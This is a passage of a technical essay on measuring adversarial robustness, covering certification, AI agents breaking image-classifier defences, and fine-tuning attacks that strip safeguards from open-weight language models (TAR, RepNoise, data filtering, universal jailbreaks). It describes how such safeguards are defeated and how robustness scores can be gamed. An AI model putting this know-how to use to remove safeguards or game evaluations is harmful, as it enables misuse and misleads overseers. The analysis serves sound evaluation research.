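The last row shows the result expected if the two models' failures were unrelated, which is the same as the result of a test that ignores the pairing. The more the models fail on the same images, the smaller the difference the paired test can detect. Evaluators can run the paired test only if they store the result for each image. To compare mean distances, they can subtract one model's distance from the other's on each image and test whether the average difference is zero.

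A paired test accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images. It doesn't correct for a weak attack or show whether retraining the same defence would give the same result. Comparing many models also requires a stricter significance threshold than comparing two. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so even if all the models were equally robust, about nine or ten pairs would pass a 5% test by chance.

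## What release and certification require of a robustness measure

A ranking only has to put models in the right order, but a release team or certification body has to decide whether one model meets a fixed requirement. Attackers will study that model before attacking it, users will send inputs that nobody chose for a test set, and developers may know in advance what the test measures. All the per-step diagnostics become less useful under these conditions, and the loss is probably largest for steps to failure.

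### A requirement needs a unit

A fixed requirement depends on a model's score, not just its rank among other models. Robust accuracy is a share of inputs and the minimum perturbation is an amount of change to the image, so an evaluator can set a requirement for either one without referring to a second model.

Steps to failure has no such fixed meaning. A rule might require a model's median count to be at least 10. In a linear model, an input with a minimum perturbation of 0.88ε fails at step 4 if the step size is ε/4 and at step 36 if it is ε/40. If that input is typical, the same model breaks the rule with the larger step size and meets it with the smaller one. A standard could fix the step size, the loss and the starting point, but the count would then describe one attack that real attackers have no reason to use.

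A limit on the loss has a similar problem, because rescaling the logits changes the loss without changing any prediction. Nobody has shown what level of gradient alignment a robust model should have. In Durgule's comparison, the more robust of the two defended models had lower alignment, so it isn't clear whether a rule should set a minimum or a maximum.

### Attackers who have read the defence

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a developer has to show that no attack works. Per-step readings, however, come from one attack on one model. An attacker who knows the defence will pick a different loss, gradient or starting point, which changes all the readings.

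Defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it are a recent example. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing framework, their robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the model's randomness properly. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies did not prevent this. A step count from the earlier attacks would have reflected the faults in those attacks rather than the robustness of the defences.

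The guidelines also say that an attack only breaks a defence if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. This is a fair rule for research, since a defence should be judged only on what was claimed for it. But a company that deploys the model is harmed by attacks outside the threat model as well as those within it. In malware detection, for instance, an attacker can change a file by any amount as long as the file still does its damage. A step count measured inside a small perturbation budget gives very little information about how well the model would resist that attacker.

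### What zero failures in 3,000 trials shows

Suppose a model survives an attack on all 3,000 inputs in a test. If the attack would succeed on a share $p$ of all such inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds on at most 0.1% of inputs like these. (When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.) Three failures instead of none would raise the limit to about 0.26%. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

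The calculation gives no upper bound on the share of inputs that have an adversarial example. The earlier two-pixel model whose gradient rounds to zero would pass 3,000 or 3 million trials of PGD started from the clean image, although a slightly different attack could break it on the first image. More trials of PGD reduce only the uncertainty about the success rate of that version of PGD.

The test inputs also have to come from the same source as those the model will receive in use. If the evaluator tests only clean-correct samples, as Durgule did for the per-step readings, the limit excludes every input that the model gets wrong without an attack, which is 16% of inputs for a model with 84% clean accuracy.

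Even a true attack success rate of 0.1% may be too high if attackers can choose what they send. An attacker who needs only one success has a 63% chance of getting it by trying the attack on 1,000 different images, and a 95% chance with 3,000.

Recording steps to failure adds almost nothing when there are no failures. Every input is censored and the survival curve is flat at 100%, so there are no failure times to extrapolate from. The loss trajectory is still useful because it can show that the attack never made progress, which would be a reason to reject the test.

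### Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound

A certificate must cover attacks that nobody has tried, so it requires a proof. Randomized smoothing is one of the few methods that provide one for large networks. It takes a vote over the network's predictions on many copies of the input, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than

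$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

in the ℓ2 norm can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so

$$R = 0.125 \times 4.652 \approx 0.58$$

This is because an attacker can only move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the centre moves by a distance $d$, the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how much probability can pass from one class to another. In the worst case, $p_A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ and $p_B$ rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. In the example, both reach 50% when $d$ is 0.58. These bounds hold however the attacker found the change, so the number of steps is irrelevant.

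Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. If 3,000 noisy copies of one image all get the same class, then by the same arithmetic as before, $p_A$ is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 0.77. Here 3,000 trials without a failure do support a guarantee against every attack within that radius, because they measure behaviour under noise that the evaluator controls and the theorem extends the result to the worst case.

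The guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

- It applies to the smoothed classifier. A company that deploys the original network without the noise and the vote gets no protection from it.
- Each certificate takes a lot of computation, commonly 100,000 noisy copies per image. Even if all of them agree, at 99.9% confidence the radius for σ = 0.25 is only about 0.95. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.
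- An ℓ2 radius covers very little in the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, 0.58 guarantees safety only against changes of up to 2.7/255 to every value, and on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph only up to 0.4/255.
- It shows that the answer is stable, which is useful only if the answer is also right.

In a widely cited 2022 result, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They used an existing diffusion model to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labeled the image. Some later papers report higher figures. A radius of 0.5 is impressive for a proof, but spread evenly over a photograph, it changes each pixel by about a third of one brightness step.

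An attack and a certificate together bound the true robust accuracy from above and below. The table shows what an evaluator could conclude about a 60% requirement if both bounds are for the same model and budget and sampling error is small.

| Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Is the requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | Yes |
| 40% | 55% | No |
| 40% | 72% | Unknown |

Most strong defended models match the case in the last row or have no certificate. A better attack or a better proof could settle such a case.

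### Inputs outside the test set

A certificate or attack result for a test image doesn't cover the next image a user sends, and robust accuracy can be much lower on new kinds of input. Xie and colleagues tested the top five ImageNet models from RobustBench on a million images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web pictures. They first removed broken links, icons and statistical outliers, so the set should contain fairly typical pictures.

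The web images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction from the one it made on the clean image. They defined relative robustness as the share of predictions that the attack did not change. All five models scored above 59% on the ImageNet test set and below 19% on the web images, and they ranked differently on the two sets. Xie and colleagues used their own 100-step attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

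The measure may account for a large part of this fall. An ImageNet model has to choose one of 1,000 classes even if the picture shows none of them. Such a guess is probably close to a decision boundary and easy to change, and replacing one wrong label with another may do no harm. Xie and colleagues also attacked CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, so each web image has a right answer. A change of 1/255 cut its accuracy from 73.74% to 21.16%. This test avoids the labelling problem but doesn't show how much of the fall in the five defended models that problem caused.

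The table compares 100-step PGD with AutoAttack on ImageNet and web images. The ImageNet columns use true labels and the web columns use relative robustness, so comparisons are valid only within each pair of columns.

| Model | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, AutoAttack | Web, PGD | Web, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed classifiers | 67.55% | 58.31% | 29.46% | 16.64% |
| Swin-L | 59.47% | 57.26% | 20.66% | 16.30% |
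| ConvNeXt-L | 58.42% | 56.42% | 20.26% | 16.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L, different training | 57.87% | 55.86% | 22.76% | 17.58% |
| Swin-B | 57.26% | 54.30% | 22.24% | 16.54% |

For every model, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is wider on the web images than on ImageNet. For four of the models, PGD is within about 3 points of AutoAttack on ImageNet, but it overstates their robustness by 3.5 to 5.7 points on the web images, where only about 17% of predictions survive. Evaluators therefore have to repeat their checks on an attack with inputs from the intended use.

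The new ranking of the models is less certain than the fall in their scores. Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 10,000 of the web images, because the full set would have taken months, and four of the five models scored within half a point of each other. The PGD figures in the table also seem to come from a sample, since all but one of the paper's 45 web-image figures are multiples of 0.02 points, as they would be with 5,000 images.

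Steps to failure would almost certainly fall on such inputs as well, since inputs near a boundary need fewer steps. The logit margin would shrink and the early loss would rise for the same reason. A pass mark set on ImageNet for any of these readings would mean something else on web pictures. The effect on gradient alignment is harder to predict, and Xie and colleagues didn't measure it.

### Automated attackers

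Delay might still have some value if it forced an attacker to hire an expert. Designing an adaptive attack used to require a researcher who understood the defence. Hiring one probably costs more than computing a few hundred extra steps, but AI agents are now reducing that cost.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests whether language-model agents can break published defences without help. One group of defences was rewritten for a self-study course to be short and easy to analyse, and the other is research code, mostly as the original developers released it.

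| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two individual models did about equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. These models were current in 2025 or earlier, so the figures are better read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

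The preprint *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 24 exercises and 51 real implementations. The agent could use the defence's code and 1,000 images, and a defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack was less than half its clean accuracy. Even a perfect attacker might therefore not break every defence, because a good adversarially trained model can keep more than half its clean accuracy. A broken implementation also doesn't always mean the method is flawed, since the benchmark may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

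The agents worked through four tasks in order. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the preprint's best agent on real code, and the table shows how many of the 51 real defences it completed each task for.

| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a multi-step attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first task, before the agent had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a software library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't contain. This protection has nothing to do with robustness, and it will disappear as agents get better at programming.

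In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, which returned the sum of the input pixels. That gradient was useless for finding adversarial inputs, but it may well have pointed the same way at every step. If so, gradient alignment would have been close to 1 throughout a failed attack.

The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. At the low end, with a 13% success rate, breaking one real defence costs about $4. At that price, a defence that only makes the standard attack slow or awkward won't delay attackers much. Delay is still of some use where the defender can cap queries, because a cheap agent can't get around the cap.

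Evaluators can also use agents to devise attacks. In experiments reported in *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that beat existing methods, and the paper argues that agent-driven attacks should be the new minimum for testing a defence. Research in 2025 had already found that many published defences for language models fail when the attacker adapts to them. An agent's failure to break a defence does not prove to a certifier that the defence is robust, but it is better evidence than the failure of a fixed attack with default settings.

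### Developers who tune to the test

A developer who has to meet a published requirement will try to improve the robustness score, and there may be easier ways to do that than making the model robust. The score can also improve without real robustness when nobody intends to cheat, as in catastrophic overfitting, where the model learns to resist only the attack it trains on.

The loss is the easiest reading to manipulate, because rescaling the logits takes one line of code. A developer can raise alignment by adding it to the training objective, as GradAlign did with a version measured at random points. A developer can also raise the step count just by making the loss surface uneven, which logit pairing seems to have done by accident. An uneven surface can inflate PGD robust accuracy too, but a stronger attack can expose this.

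Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is much safer to publish as a target. The proof holds regardless of how the developer trained the model, so the only honest way to raise the figure is to make more answers both correct and provably stable. Averages over certificates lose this advantage. For example, the average certified radius rewarded a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a model below the requirement passes by luck. Suppose the requirement is 60%, and a developer submits 20 versions of a model whose true accuracy under the test attack is 59%. If each test uses 3,000 fresh images and accepts any result of at least 60%, a single version has about a 13% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 94%. The certifier can limit the number of attempts or require a result far enough above 60% that a pass is unlikely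 to be due to luck.

Keeping the test images private also helps. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets in a defence if they are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. The same conditions suit a certifier's test, because the certifier can draw new images and random starts each time, and the developer learns little about them from a plain pass or fail.

### What laws and standards ask for

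Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to threats that include adversarial examples. The Article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack or a pass mark. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

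Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one standard on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and another on cybersecurity (prEN 18282). The choice of metrics in these drafts will matter more to developers than the wording of Article 15.

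The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals directly with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Steps to failure would count as empirical. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region. A third part, on statistical methods, has been in preparation.

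The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* in March 2025. It is a voluntary reference and sets no thresholds. For attacks that alter a model's inputs, it identifies adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have held up best, and discusses the drawbacks of each.

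Steps to failure does not appear to qualify as a measure of robustness under any of these texts. It still has a smaller role under the AI Act, which requires a provider's technical documentation to describe the metrics used for robustness and include the provider's test logs. A survival curve that has levelled off would be useful evidence in that documentation that the provider didn't stop its attack too early.

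## Step counts as evidence for releasing open-weight language models

Some developers publish a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer can no longer filter requests, block users or withdraw it. The only safeguards left are in the weights, which users can change by training the model further (fine-tuning). Researchers who try to make safeguards last therefore report the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, which is sometimes in the thousands. A developer could offer this number as evidence that a release is safe.

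### Fine-tuning as an attack

The attacker collects text showing what the safeguard is meant to suppress and trains the model on it. In the simplest form, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, $B_t$ is the batch of text used at step $t$ and $L$ is the loss on that text. The learning rate η does the job of PGD's step size. The sign is negative because this attacker wants a low loss on the chosen text, whereas a PGD attacker wants a high loss on the true label.

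An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model can change every weight by any amount, as long as the model stays useful, so there is no perturbation budget and no projection step as there is in projected gradient descent (PGD). The number of steps to failure also depends on the training text and its random order, which have no equivalent in PGD. PGD has to start again for every image, whereas one successful fine-tuning run removes the safeguard for all requests, and the attacker can share the fine-tuned model.

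An attacker with unlimited resources could defeat any safeguard on an open-weight model by retraining the model from scratch, so a safeguard can only increase the effort that misuse takes. This makes the case for measuring effort stronger than it is for image classifiers, where some inputs have no adversarial example at all, but it doesn't show that steps are a good measure of effort.

Failure is also harder to define than for an image classifier, whose prediction is either right or wrong, because suppressed knowledge can return gradually. Many evaluations track its return with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. Suppose accuracy rises linearly from 25% to 65% over 1,000 steps. The safeguard fails at step 250 if the accuracy limit is 35%, and at step 750 if it is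 55%.

### A safeguard trained against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted adversarial training to this problem. Their method, TAR, first suppresses the unwanted knowledge and then trains the weights to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

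TAR's first term simulates short fine-tuning attacks and penalises the model if they would bring the knowledge back. The second preserves the model's other abilities. Adversarial training for images looks for the worst change within a budget, but TAR averages over a sample of attacks, so TAR protects less well against unusual attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with limited compute, for example enough for 500 steps. They reasoned that anyone who had enough compute for a large fraction of the original training could build a model without safeguards. They tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where lower is safer.

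| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks, average | Best other safeguard after attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR did much better than the alternatives on average, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points. A second version, meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests, helped less. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

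The loss trajectory helped Tamirisa and colleagues design their method. When they trained the model to maximise the attacker's cross-entropy, the attacker's loss shot up in the first few steps and then quickly fell again, so the training only delayed the attack. They switched to an entropy-based loss, which eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated runs.

### Repeating the same attacks

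*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The later version claims resistance to attacks of only hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the released biology model five times each, using the original code, 1,000 steps and different random seeds. Two of these attacks had originally failed completely, and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the model without TAR. The published figures were within the range of the five runs, so they weren't mistakes, but an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result.

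In the runs that failed, the loss spiked in the first few steps, probably because very large gradients damaged the model before it could learn anything. A slightly different training schedule avoided most of the spike and recovered the knowledge much more reliably. As with adversarial logit pairing, much of the apparent resistance came from obstructing one version of the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues averaged their results in a way that made this harder to see. In biology, 20 of the 28 attacks in the early version were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two used a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Both largely defeated TAR, and Tamirisa and colleagues reported this, but the two results barely affected the average.

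Some of the knowledge was recoverable without any training. When Qi and colleagues asked the first released TAR model the WMDP questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. If the failure limit were 40% accuracy, this model's steps to failure would be zero. A second release fixed the problem but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

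Fine-tuning TAR on harmless text that its developers had meant it to retain also restored most of the suppressed knowledge. The same happened with RepNoise, a safeguard that is meant to turn the model's internal representation of harmful material into noise. Its developers had reported that a model protected this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues largely undid the protection by training on 100 harmless examples. In both cases, the safeguard seems to have hidden the information without removing it.

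### Removing the knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about hazardous biology in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Before training, they searched the documents for terms linked to hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8–9% of them. The weaker one used a small classifier to keep flagged but harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training and didn't noticeably lower scores on standard tests of general ability.

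The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training. Earlier work had typically undone those safeguards within a few hundred steps. They compared the methods on the same base architecture with the same attacks, so the difference is probably due to the models themselves.

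The test with harmless text supports this. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, but had no effect on the filtered models. If the knowledge isn't in the weights, unrelated training can't bring it back. The test is more informative than the step count because it helps explain why the attack took so long.

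The runs ended after two passes through the available text, so 10,000 steps is only a lower bound on what those attacks needed to succeed. Another attack might need fewer steps, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some could be more effective. They also acknowledge that they tested only fairly small models on multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was included in the question, a weakness that fine-tuning steps don't measure. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage at the same time.

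### Converting steps into compute

A step has no fixed size. It might process a few thousand tokens or more than a hundred thousand, and each token takes more computation in a larger model. A standard estimate of the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more.

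The table applies this to three hypothetical attacks of 1,000 steps, assuming one accelerator (a chip used for AI training) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Parameters | Tokens per step | Total operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes |
| 7 billion | 128,000 | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 hours |
| 70 billion | 128,000 | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 37 hours |

The step count is the same in every row, but the last attack needs 320 times as much computation as the first.

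For O'Brien and colleagues' attack, the estimate is

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or a little under nine hours on the same accelerator. The actual attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If that is the time for one run, it comes to 34 chip-hours, about four times the estimate, so the assumed speed was optimistic for their setup. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $100.

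The attack took about 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model. This fraction is more useful than the raw step count because it compares the attack with the attacker's alternative, training a model from scratch. It suggests that the filtered model withstood only a very small part of the effort an attacker might be willing to make.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and text about real weapons could be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute.

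If so, evaluators should report how much relevant text the attack needed, because a second pass through the same documents doubles the step count without new text. But the difficulty of getting relevant text protects only models that really lack the knowledge. Attacks on TAR and RepNoise succeeded with ordinary harmless text.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Later work has tried to make the tests more comparable. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. It also reports that developers of safeguards often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that when other researchers attack the safeguards, the best withstand only several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues tested a safeguard they had developed themselves, so an independent test of their figure would be especially valuable.

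Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure safety throughout fine-tuning. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is substantially more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their score, the tamper resistance integral, is

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

where safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The published scores are all below 1, so they seem to be averages over the run. Multiplying the two quantities stops a model from scoring well by becoming useless.

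Like the restricted mean for PGD, the score depends on where the evaluator stops, here 500 steps. On an 8-billion-parameter model, 500 steps require at most about 8 million tokens, or 16 minutes of computation at the assumed speed. Failing at step 400 instead of step 50 therefore adds about 11 minutes, which matters little to an attacker.

The ranking needs careful interpretation. TAR came last of 11 models with a score of 0.145 (0.161 in the text), mainly because its general ability collapsed. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below chance. It probably failed to give readable answers, so its true knowledge is unclear. A version of Llama 3 with another safeguard scored 0.321, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. With 100 questions per benchmark, that gap is too small to show that the safeguard helped.

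Fine-tuning may not be the attacker's easiest option. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that people running a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal representations without changing any weights, and with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires. A safeguard could withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and still fail against these attacks.

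### Effort in release decisions

Few developers publish enough about their testing to show whether step counts influence their release decisions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests. It identified only one exception, OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025). *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no public evidence that leading developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed.

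Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the fine-tuned model with others, including its own closed model o3. The comparison, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), contributed to the decision to release. This approach assumes that attackers will defeat the safeguards, so the number of steps they need doesn't matter. It still depends on the quality of the attack, since poor fine-tuning would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

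The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported effort as expert time. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. Expert time includes the work of devising an attack, which a step count leaves out. For example, Qi and colleagues had to work out why TAR was resisting before they could design a more reliable attack. Once someone has published the method, though, the next attacker needs much less time.

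Step counts are most trustworthy when nobody is trying to remove the safeguard. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents might remove a safeguard by accident, and a step count measured on harmless text is a reasonable guide to that risk. Evaluators can also use counts to compare safeguards if they test each one with the same attacks, data and model size. For deliberate misuse, a single count mostly reflects the attack the evaluator chose. A rule requiring a minimum number of steps would have the same flaw as a similar rule for PGD, because a lower learning rate can raise the count.

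Qi and colleagues suggest basing more limited claims on the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a language model would state the attacker's skill, methods, data and compute, and give the worst result over repeated runs. But a 15-minute delay is useful for a safe because an alarm may bring the police. With a closed model, hours of delay similarly give the developer a chance to notice and block the attacker. Once the weights are public, the attacker can work in private for as long as necessary, and the developer cannot intervene.
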